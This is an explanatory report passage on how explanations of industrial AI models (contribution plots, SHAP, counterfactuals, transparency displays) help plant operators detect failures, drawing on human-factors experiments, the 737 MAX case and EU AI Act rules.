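Many explanations divide a model's output among its inputs. The oldest form in process plants is the contribution plot, which accompanies monitors based on principal component analysis. Such a monitor reconstructs each reading from the usual correlations and adds up the squared errors (the SPE). Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *ABIGX*, give the contribution of reading i as its own part of that sum:

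contribution of i = (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

Here z is the rescaled reading and ẑ the reconstructed value. The plot is a bar chart of these numbers.

Suppose the reactor's monitor uses three measurements: the reactor temperature, the temperature of the water leaving the jacket, and the purity. Normally the two temperatures rise together while purity falls, and each pair of measurements has a correlation of magnitude 0.9. Now both temperatures are two standard deviations above normal, but the purity reading has not moved. The monitor keeps one direction and reconstructs the three values as +1.33, +1.33 and −1.33. The SPE is 2.67, about three times its 99% limit. Purity contributes 1.78 of this and each temperature 0.44. The thermometers are working correctly, but they contribute to the SPE because the false purity reading has distorted the reconstruction, an effect engineers call smearing.

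Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Starting from a baseline in which every reading is normal, the software puts in the current readings one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, use SHAP, a popular method of this kind. In slightly different notation, their formula is

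φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where M is the number of readings, the sum covers every group S that leaves out reading i, and v(S) is the output when only the readings in S have their current values.

In the example, the SPE starts at zero. If the reactor temperature is the first to be changed from its normal value to its current one, the SPE rises by 2.67, and changing the jacket temperature then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the jacket temperature adds 2.67 and the reactor temperature adds nothing. Each temperature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is 1.33. The purity instrument is the only faulty one, but its Shapley value is zero because its current reading equals the normal value and so adds nothing in any order.

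A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. Zhuo and colleagues describe an older method, fault reconstruction, that works this way. It adjusts one reading at a time to find the value that minimizes the squared prediction error (SPE).

| Measurement (distance from normal) | Contribution to SPE | Shapley value | Lowest SPE from changing this reading alone |
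|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature (+2) | 0.44 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Jacket water temperature (+2) | 0.44 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Purity reading (0) | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |

The counterfactual explanation is the clearest here. The flag would clear if the purity sensor read two standard deviations lower, but no change to any single temperature would clear it.

The first two columns disagree because they use different baselines. The Shapley calculation compares the plant with an average day, while the contribution plot compares it with the nearest state the monitor would accept, in which the temperatures are high and the purity is low. SHAP software commonly replaces the single average day with a sample of past records, but this gives purity about −0.07, which is no more helpful. Anyone buying such a tool for a plant should therefore ask which baseline it uses.

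Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The Tennessee Eastman plant's 52 variables form about 4.5 quadrillion groups, so software has to approximate the values. Even the counterfactual only identifies the reading that does not fit, and that reading may be correct if the catalyst has changed.

### Past events, rules and causes

People often explain an odd reading by recalling the last time it happened. ABB's tool lets an operator mark part of a trend on the screen and search the plant's history for similar ones. In a test on records of repeated pump trips, the search found similar earlier trips that service reports had traced to low suction pressure. This works only if the event has happened before and somebody recorded the cause. For the reactor, a search for hours at 181 °C with 99.2% purity might return a week when that reading was correct because the catalyst was fresh.

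The tool also extracts typical responses from the log of operators' past actions, but the log doesn't show whether those actions were right. If operators usually acknowledged a flag and waited, the tool would present that as the standard response. Before acting, an operator can try a change in a "what-if" model. Tan and colleagues explain that conventional simulators run only five to ten times faster than a typical oil or chemical process, so testing a change that takes an hour to settle would take 6 to 12 minutes. They trained a neural network to predict the results faster, and on Draugen it predicted the effect of pump-speed changes ten minutes ahead. They call the test successful but give no error figures.

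Engineers can also use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, note that linear models are easy to interpret but perform poorly on complex problems, and that decision trees are unstable. Engineers can instead keep the complex model and train a simple one to imitate it. The rule "raise the set point by a degree when the purity reading is above 99.2%" might match the reactor's optimiser in 98 hours out of 100. The operator can't tell from the rule which two hours it doesn't match, and they may well be the unusual ones.

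None of these methods shows how a fault spreads from one part of the plant to another. In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025) try to show this for the Tennessee Eastman plant. They use SHAP to choose the most influential variables, as few as 10 of the 52, and then run five algorithms that draw arrows from causes to effects. They report that the graphs agree strikingly with SHAP's findings, but some agreement is expected because the graphs contain only variables chosen with SHAP. The graphs also can't contain loops, although a controller creates one when it adjusts a valve in response to temperature and the valve then changes the temperature. ABB starts from the plant's layout and uses statistics to confirm the links that the layout suggests. This rules out some impossible causes but depends on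 accurate drawings.

A physical explanation can be as short as the comparison behind the flag, that one degree hotter should have lowered purity by 0.1 points. An operator can check this with mental arithmetic. The explanation covers why the supervisor raised the flag but not how the optimiser works, which the operator does not need to know to act.

### Text written by a language model

Language models can turn any of this material into ordinary sentences, and the safest arrangement limits them to little more than that. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States for settings such as nuclear plants. In it, a diagnostic tool finds the fault by comparing plant data with physical models, and a language model explains the result.

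In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a small OpenAI model wrote a description for each row of a table that links faults to protective actions. The model received only the fault, the equipment and the required action, all from a knowledge graph of the plant. A qualitative check found that the descriptions were accurate and included no invented equipment. Because the model had so little input, its descriptions make the table easier to read but can't give reasons that the table lacks.

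The risk is greater when the language model also decides what the fault is. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven recent language models a summary of process data from 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs. They identified the fault class correctly in 64.7% of cases. With a specialist classifier's prediction added to the input, their accuracy rose to 77.4%, still below the 83.3% that the classifier achieved alone. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the language model's first answer was wrong, and in 140 of these the model's final answer was still wrong. The models less often replaced a correct first answer with a wrong prediction from the classifier (15 of 99 cases).

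Kim chose the specialist tool because it made enough mistakes to study disagreements, so the size of the gap may not apply elsewhere. The study scored only diagnoses, but any explanation that accompanied those 140 answers would have supported the wrong diagnosis, probably as fluently as explanations of correct answers. A plant that uses a language model to write explanations should display the specialist tool's own diagnosis next to the text.

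### Levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a framework for what an automated agent should show the person supervising it. They had military robots and similar agents in mind. People understand a situation by noticing what is there, grasping what it means and anticipating what comes next, and the framework has a level for each step. The first level shows the agent's current state, actions and goals. The second adds its reasons, including its constraints. The third adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

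In the reactor, the optimiser and the AI supervisor can each be transparent at every level.

| Level | Optimiser | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State and intent | In control at 181 °C, aiming for maximum output at 99.2% purity | Flag active on the purity sensor, fallback due at 14:00 |
| 2. Reasons | The purity reading leaves room for a higher temperature | The reading has been higher than the temperature implies for most of a day |
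| 3. Projection and uncertainty | Purity will stay at 99.2% after another degree | Product will fall below 99.0% in about 24 hours if the drift continues, but a catalyst change would alter this |

The optimiser's column is complete and consistent, but it is wrong because every entry depends on the same false reading. Adding levels to a display therefore does not replace a second source of evidence. The framework is useful as a checklist for what a display omits. For example, contribution plots and Shapley values belong to the second level and do not show how much time is left.

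The third level is the hardest to fill honestly, because few plants have enough past cases to calibrate a percentage. A condition such as "if the drift continues" is often more informative than an unsupported "87% confident", and an operator can check whether it still holds.

### What people in industry ask for

*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Data scientists were the largest group, although the paper gives their number as 19 in one place and 11 in another. Some data scientists already used feature attributions extensively to find errors in their models. Many also found explanations helpful for talking to process experts, if the explanations used terms those experts knew. But explanations often did not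 help them decide whether a model was ready to use.

The interviews yielded 14 requirements for monitoring a model in service, including the type of error, its cause, its urgency, recommended actions, what will happen if nobody acts, and how certain the result is. Highlighting the important features is only one of the 14. Some interviewees thought operators and service technicians should do the monitoring, while others thought it needed data scientists. For some uses, interviewees would watch only a business measure such as throughput. That would be a mistake in the reactor, because output rises as the sensor drifts.

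The sample included no plant operators. The interviews in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) are closer to factory work, but they cover only a few people, labelled A to D. Two of them thought graphs and dashboards were not useful for operators. One said that new operators welcome any help, including explanations, and that team leaders can also use graphs to improve the process. Process engineers might not study every decision, but they would study everything that went wrong, and they wanted models to be as transparent as possible. One interviewee warned that tailoring explanations to each operator would make work harder for the team leaders and engineers whom operators call for help, because they would find a different display each time.

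*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, 2023) similarly distinguishes end users, such as machine operators and maintenance staff, from domain experts, such as process engineers. A domain expert who sees that a model gives a feature far too much weight can work with its developers to correct it, but an operator on shift can't retrain the model.

Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, conclude that feature attributions are "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". Their survey covers a core of 39 papers, and this point comes from an earlier review, not from interviews with operators. Their example is a system that estimates workers' fatigue. It identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors, neither of which shows what to change. They would prefer an instruction such as lowering a workbench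 to reduce overhead reaching. *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (2021) likewise recommends that explanations meant to support action focus on features people can act on.

That advice needs a qualification for a plant where the AI may be wrong. "Raise the set point by one degree" is actionable, but if a sensor is drifting, it is also the wrong instruction. An instruction has to come with at least one reason that the operator can check against something else. Evidence about what operators want is also thin, since most of it comes from engineers, managers and literature reviews. A plant could learn more by asking its own operators what they looked for after the last few flags.

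### One flag, three readers

The same flag on the purity sensor needs a different explanation for each person who has to deal with it.

The operator has two minutes to decide what to do next. The set point has risen by a degree since yesterday, but the purity reading has not fallen as it should. That one comparison is enough to justify ordering a laboratory sample. Reading a contribution plot would take up some of the two minutes and lead to the same decision.

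The process engineer has a day to find the cause. Useful material includes the trends since the last laboratory result, the sensor's calibration record, the contributions and counterfactuals for the flag, and similar past events. The engineer can also rerun the optimiser offline with the purity reading replaced by the estimated 99.1%. If the optimiser lowers the set point, the model is probably sound and the input was bad. If it still raises the set point, the model has a fault of its own, and repairing the sensor will not be enough.

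An auditor with a month cares more about whether the whole arrangement works than about this sensor. Delseny and colleagues point out that a machine learning component's behavior depends largely on data, rather than on instructions as in ordinary software. Reading the code is therefore not enough. The auditor also needs the readings from the time of each flag, the versions of both models, the thresholds and any changes to them, what the operator saw and did, and what the laboratory found. The plant should save each explanation as the operator saw it, because a retrained model may produce a different one for the same data.

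Decker and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how deep such a check should go. Some thought certifiers need only test a model's outputs on hidden data, while others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand the model in depth. Tests with injected faults would show how often the reactor's supervisor names the right instrument, which no explanation of a single flag can show.

### Plausible, but true of the model?

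An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to somebody who knows the process, without being faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually used. Suppose a supervisor has learned to recognise sensor faults from the time of day, because in its training records they always followed the morning calibration. An engineer would accept an explanation that cited the purity sensor, but the explanation would be unfaithful, and the supervisor would miss the same fault at night.

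Gravanis and colleagues compared two explanation methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, on one neural network that diagnoses faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant. Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline to the current readings and adds up how strongly the output responds to each reading along that path. For fault 11, a disturbance in the reactor's cooling water, both methods ranked the same three variables highest: the reactor temperature, the cooling-water temperature and the cooling-water flow.

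SHAP and integrated gradients differed on fault 8, a random variation in the composition of a feed, which the network identified with 99% accuracy. SHAP ranked the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water highest, while integrated gradients ranked the temperature and flow of the reactor's cooling water highest. On the same normalised scale, compressor work scored 5.04 with SHAP and −0.18 with integrated gradients. An operator would have gone to a different part of the plant depending on which method the supplier had installed. The methods also differed on three other faults.

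The researchers thought SHAP might be more informative because the variables it chose had moved further from normal. This makes its choices more plausible, but neither this nor high accuracy shows which variables the network relied on.

Zhuo and colleagues measured faithfulness and closeness to the real cause separately on 14 Tennessee Eastman faults. To test faithfulness, they started with normal readings and substituted the faulty values one by one, beginning with those the explanation ranked highest. If the ranking is faithful, the model's fault score rises quickly. To test closeness to the real cause, they scored how well each explanation ranked the known root variables above the others, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

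| Method, applied to a neural-network classifier | Faithfulness to the model | Closeness to the real cause |
|---|---|---|
| ABIGX (the researchers' own) | 0.890 | 0.557 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 0.415 |
| Saliency map | 0.732 | 0.573 |
| ABIGX, one variable at a time | 0.723 | 0.584 |

The explanation most faithful to the model was not the closest to the cause of the fault. The difference was larger for a second model, which only detected that something was wrong. Zhuo and colleagues' own method, ABIGX, was again the most faithful of the five tested, but it came fourth on closeness to the cause, and all five scored below 0.5. A likely reason is that control loops pass a disturbance from one variable to another. A model can therefore detect a fault by its effects, and a faithful explanation then lists those effects rather than the cause.

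Even a successful explanation may not identify the cause. In *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023), SHAP ranked the stripper temperature highest for fault 10 and the reactor temperature highest for fault 11, and the paper counts both as the true root-cause variables. But fault 10 is a disturbance in the temperature of a feed, and fault 11 is a disturbance in the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor. The plant measures neither temperature, so any attribution can at best identify the nearest measured variable.

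Engineers can run both checks before they show operators an explanation. They can inject a known fault into a simulation and see whether the explanation names the right instrument, and they can reset the named readings to normal and see whether the flag clears. In the three-reading example, the Shapley values pass the second check because resetting both temperatures clears the flag, but they fail the first because both thermometers were working correctly.

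## How much explanation does a human supervisor need?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and identify the right instrument without improving anyone's decisions. Researchers test whether it helps by showing it to one group but not another and counting how often each group accepts good outputs and rejects bad ones. Most of these studies use students and simplified tasks. The experiments closest to industrial work took place in an electronics factory and a simulated nuclear control room.

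### Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers had almost 14 years' experience on average and knew the products. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject the same 200 printed circuit boards from photographs. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component.

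All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI model's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the AI had detected a possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores.

| Measure | AI alone | Workers with the score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
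|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | – | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers with only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they often overruled it when it was right. The AI's rates imply it was wrong on five of the 200 images (two missed defects and three false alarms). The average worker with only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions, compared with about 3 for the average worker with a heatmap. This difference accounts for roughly 95% of the gap in total errors between the groups.

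The heatmap also helped workers catch the AI's mistakes, but there is less evidence for this. The percentages are consistent with groups of 22 and 26 people, which would mean that workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of 110 wrong predictions and those with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130. At five seconds an image, the AI made a mistake about every three and a half minutes, whereas the reactor's model fails once in 1,000 hours. The experiment cannot show whether people would still study a heatmap after months without an error.

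A heatmap shows the worker which spot on the board to compare with the picture of a faultless board. Everything needed to check the AI is on the screen. Highlighting the reactor's purity reading would be less useful, because the operator would need other evidence to judge it.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, again because they followed more of the AI's correct predictions. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for radiologists without heatmaps. That difference could be due to chance, since the AI was wrong on only about five X-rays, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors. A likely reason is that a faint lesion is hard to confirm or rule out even for someone who knows where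 to look, while a missing component is obvious.

### Transparent automation in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear plant simulators. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and programs that switch on a group of components in sequence. This automation can act without the crew noticing. The more transparent version made its activity visible.

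The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes process displays that showed automatic activity next to the components, and further displays that gave details of controllers and programs. With this information, crews responded faster to upsets, detected more process deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. In one experiment that also used spoken messages, operators reported better awareness of the situation when a message gave both the failed equipment and the reason, but not when it left out the reason.

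The third experiment, described in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), tested automation that ran the whole plant. The automation took the reactor from cold start-up to 50% power, and operators stepped in when equipment failed. The transparent version added two displays showing the current step, alerts, planned actions, and a record of what the automation had done. These displays didn't improve the operators' awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals, and operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

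Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The experiment cannot isolate that cause, because it differed from the other two in both the type of automation and where the information appeared. The operators had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The displays may also have had little to correct. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for signs that operators had lost track of the plant, asked experts to examine 17 probable cases, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

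The reactor's optimiser resembles both types of automation, because it changes a single set point, as a component controller might, but also sets the plant's goals. A plant could still copy the design that worked by putting a short line beside the temperature set point, such as "raised 1 °C by the optimiser since yesterday". A separate page about the optimiser's reasoning would be closer to the design that did not work.

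### What the wider research finds

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work that met their criteria. About half were military, the nuclear studies all came from one paper, and none involved a chemical plant. They grouped the experiments by the task the person had to do.

| The person's role | Papers | Effect of greater transparency |
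|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Better decisions in three papers and no effect in one; no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload; no such benefit in the nuclear start-up or when supervising a robot in a maze |
| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear, partly because few of the papers measured performance |

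More information did not usually overload people, since only two of the 17 papers recorded a rise in workload. However, 12 of the papers used participants with no expertise in the work, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The papers also reported their statistics too inconsistently for the reviewers to combine the results into an average effect.

A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues covered both normal operation and failures of the automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises its findings as a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed. By the usual convention, a large effect means that the averages of two groups differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the information then does better than about 79% of people without it. For a medium effect, the figures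 are 0.5 standard deviations and 69%. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency makes people depend more on automation, which helps only while the automation is right.

An average effect of this size allows exceptions. Atkinson, Stensrud and McSorley studied software agents that stand in for crew members when the US Navy trains people for its P-8A aircraft. Greater transparency raised the trainees' workload without improving their performance or awareness. By contrast, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 professional ship's navigators with an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload, so professionals can benefit as well as students.

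### Reasons helped, but confidence ratings did not

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared two ways to warn a person about a model's bad outputs, showing how sure the model is and showing its reasons. In their experiment, 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed how the aid made its calculations and how conditions such as the weather would affect each vehicle. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation.

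Students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload when they had the fuller reasons. The confidence rating had no overall effect on any of these. When the aid was rated only somewhat confident, students rejected more of both its wrong and its correct advice, and took longer to decide. The rating changed how readily they accepted advice (their response criterion, in signal-detection terms) without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

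When there are only two options, rejecting low-confidence advice indiscriminately helps only if the advice is wrong more than half the time. Suppose an aid makes 100 low-confidence recommendations, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. If the rating leads people to reject an extra 10% of each group, they avoid four errors and make six new ones. A low rating would be more useful if it made people study the aid's reasons more closely. If it had done so, the fuller reasons should have helped students most when they also had the ratings, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no such interaction.

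A confidence rating might be worth more in a plant, because the operator can order a laboratory sample instead of accepting or rejecting a set point immediately, and a sample is cheap compared with the possible loss. An older experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe gives some support for ratings. Pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and those who saw its current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw the ratings rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

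Pharmer and colleagues tested two kinds of transparency in a simulation where participants steered a ship away from a collision. An aid recommended turning left or right, and was correct in 28 of the 32 cases where the ship had to turn. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students learned beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. They followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier study, who followed it 71% of the time, and they kept a safer distance. In the second experiment, half the participants also saw a confidence rating with each recommendation, but the ratings brought no benefit.

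The result for instructions is weaker than it looks because the aid had also changed. In the earlier study, its calculations ignored the rules of navigation, which favour turning right. Participants followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. People will agree more often with an aid that accounts for rules they already know, even if nobody explains it. The evidence that the confidence rating failed is more convincing because it comes from a direct comparison and matches the result for uncrewed vehicles. In both ship experiments, people's stated trust in the aid was only weakly related to how often they followed it, so a survey of operators' trust would be a poor substitute for recording their decisions.

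### Why the results differ

One reason is that an explanation helps an operator decide whether to accept or reject a proposed set point, but it is just more to read for an operator who is monitoring an optimiser and has no particular decision to make at that moment. This fits the clearer results for proposals in van de Merwe's review. It also suggests that an explanation of the optimiser will be most useful when the AI supervisor raises a flag, because the operator then has a decision to make.

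Timing matters for the same reason. With the more sensitive detector, the reactor's AI supervisor raises about 21 flags per 1,000 hours. Spending two minutes on the explanation for each flag would take the operator 42 minutes in total. Checking a permanent explanation page for one minute every hour would take nearly 17 hours, almost all of it while nothing was wrong. Explanations also have to suit the time available for each decision. The factory workers had about ten seconds per image, and participants in the ship study had eight seconds to choose a turn, which was enough time for a heatmap but not for a page of text.

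Heatmaps helped untrained people almost as much as factory workers. When Senoner and colleagues gave the factory task to untrained people recruited online, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. Anyone can see that a component is missing once a heatmap marks the gap. Expertise should matter more when the check requires knowledge, such as knowing that an extra degree of heat lowers purity by 0.1 points. Experts may also respond differently from students in ways that laboratory studies do not predict. Jamieson and Skraaning report that, over twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models from human-factors research have been of little use for predicting operators' performance.

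Many of the results also depend on how often the aid was wrong. If an explanation makes people agree with an aid more often, their accuracy improves as long as the aid is usually right. In two earlier studies, Tatasciore and colleagues found that transparency biased people towards agreeing and helped them accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. They also cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. In another, by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency did not stop people from accepting wrong advice when they knew the aid was highly reliable. Those participants may not have examined the reasons closely enough to check the advice.

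This is a serious problem when the model being supervised is reliable. Suppose that explanations prevent needless interventions in 5% of the hours when the reactor's model is working, but make the operator 20 percentage points less likely to catch a failure. Over 1,000 hours with one failure, the operator makes about 50 fewer needless interventions and misses an average of 0.2 more failures, so accuracy rises by almost five percentage points. But if a needless intervention costs $200 and a missed failure costs $100,000, the explanations save about $10,000 and cost an average of $20,000. A supplier who reports only that explanations improve accuracy therefore leaves out the most important figure, which is how often people reject the model's outputs when it is wrong.

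The best explanations in these experiments gave people something to check. The factory workers could look at the highlighted component, and the students could compare the aid's calculation with the conditions on the map. People could not check a confidence rating, because nothing else on the screen could show whether "somewhat confident" was justified. This accounts for much of the difference between how well reasons and ratings worked, but it does not explain every result. The nuclear crews could have compared the automation's planned steps with the plant, but they had too much else to watch.

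### Must the supervisor understand the model?

Some engineers and researchers argue that nobody can supervise a model without understanding how it works. Others reply that operators need only a model whose reliability has been tested and a clear view of the process. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes three depths of understanding for operators of nuclear plants. Operators with full comprehension know the automation's inner workings. Those with attainable comprehension have a simplified account that lets them justify its decisions. At the level of minimal comprehension, the automation runs invisibly in the background.

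Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of pilots understanding too little about an automated system. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down when it should not have. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new aircraft, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was active. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the case as a catastrophic failure of transparency.

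The case is only partial evidence against the claim that tested reliability and a view of the process are enough. The pilots could see that the nose was dropping, but they did not know that a hidden system was causing it, which sensor that system relied on, or how to stop it. They could have known these things without a deep understanding of the software. Boeing had also wrongly presumed that MCAS was fail-safe, so its reliability with a faulty sensor was assumed rather than tested.

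Car manufacturers have had much better results with invisible automation. Electronic stability control corrects a skid silently, and Skraaning and colleagues say it saves thousands of lives a year. A driver would gain nothing from an explanation in the middle of a skid. They conclude that the 737 MAX is a warning about invisible automation, not a refutation of it, and suggest that MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree. They also think that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them.

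Testing also has limits. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours without a failure, or four months. For one failure in 10,000 hours, they need almost three and a half years. Both figures assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate and that conditions during the test match those in service. Changing the feedstock or retraining the model breaks these assumptions. An operator who understands what the model depends on can respond to a condition that nobody tested, such as a technician leaving the purity sensor's sample line half closed.

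To see the process clearly, the reactor's operator also needs evidence from outside the model's inputs. Otherwise, the operator will see only a steady but false purity reading. Even a full understanding of the optimiser would not reveal the error, because the optimiser responds correctly to the reading it receives.

Neither claim holds as it stands. An operator needs to know what the deployed model controls, which readings it depends on, where it has worked reliably, how it has failed in tests, and how to switch it off, but not how each layer of a neural network transforms its inputs. This position is closest to attainable comprehension, but adds independent evidence about the process. It is a judgement based on cases and related experiments, because none of the studies here compared the two claims directly.

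A simulator experiment could test how much explanation a supervisor needs. Licensed crews would run a plant with an optimiser whose purity sensor slowly drifts. One group would get an explanation of the optimiser's decisions, another an independent estimate of purity, a third both, and a fourth neither. Researchers would count the drifts each group caught and its needless interventions. If the independent estimate alone worked as well as both together, explaining the optimiser to the crew would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The results might differ for a fault in the optimiser itself, so some runs would need to include such a fault.

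### How much to show for each task

How much explanation a supervisor needs depends on the task. The evidence is strongest for noticing and diagnosing problems, weaker for choosing an action, and absent for reviewing events afterwards.

| Task | What to show | Experimental support | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | The model's recent actions, next to the equipment they affect | Nuclear crews detected more deviations with this kind of display for component automation, and fewer with separate displays for plant-wide automation | An optimiser's changes to set points will be easier to notice in the same way |
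| Diagnosing it | The suspect item, the reason for suspicion, and something to check it against | Heatmaps helped factory workers overrule wrong predictions; nuclear crews reported better awareness when messages gave the reason for a failure | Comparing purity with temperature will help an operator as a highlighted component helps an inspector |
| Choosing an action | The reasons for a proposal and its predicted effects, not just a confidence rating | Reasons improved decisions about proposals, mostly among students and in military tasks | Operators will reject the rare bad proposal from a very reliable model |
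| Reviewing afterwards | Full records and detailed explanations of the model | None from these experiments | Engineers will find causes that operators could not have found during the event |

Noticing a possible error requires the least explanation. The operator only has to see that the model has acted and that it may be wrong, and a statistical monitor is usually better than a person at spotting a slow drift. Even a short line on the process display takes up space and attention, so engineers should show one only for actions that could affect the product or safety. A plant can test whether the line helps by counting how many injected faults its operators detect with and without it.

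For diagnosis, the explanation should identify a check the operator has time to carry out. An operator with a day to respond can send a sample to the laboratory, but one with seven minutes needs a second reading on the same screen. If there is no second reading, a more detailed explanation will not make up for it.

The inference about choosing an action is the most doubtful in the table. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, so students had good reason to examine them. An operator whose model has been right for months has much less reason to do so, and the findings on highly reliable aids suggest that the operator will skim the model's reasons and accept its proposal. Asking the operator to make one specific check before a large or unusual change to a set point might help more than adding detail to every proposal, although none of these experiments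 tried it.

Reviewers can use much more detail than operators because they don't have to act immediately and have time to compare several explanations of the same event. Skraaning and colleagues want automation to be traceable, meaning that plant owners and regulators can find out how and why it failed and prevent a repeat. The overload that may have hurt the nuclear crews is much less of a concern for reviewers, but misleading explanations are still a concern. A reviewer who accepts one may repair the wrong part and return the faulty model to service.

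## What do regulators and safety standards require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers in detail what an operator must be able to see and do, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Britain applies its general workplace safety law instead. Neither law sets a figure for how often a person must catch a failing model, although engineers who design protective systems have long had to estimate how reliably people respond to alarms.

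### Which industrial models are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of where a plant uses it or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this entry covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists product laws, including those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

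Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list chemical production. Software that protects a power grid can therefore be classed as high-risk, while the same software in a chemical plant is not, unless it is part of a regulated product such as a pressure vessel.

Much depends on the term "safety component", which the EU redefined in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, or Digital Omnibus on AI. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, automation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

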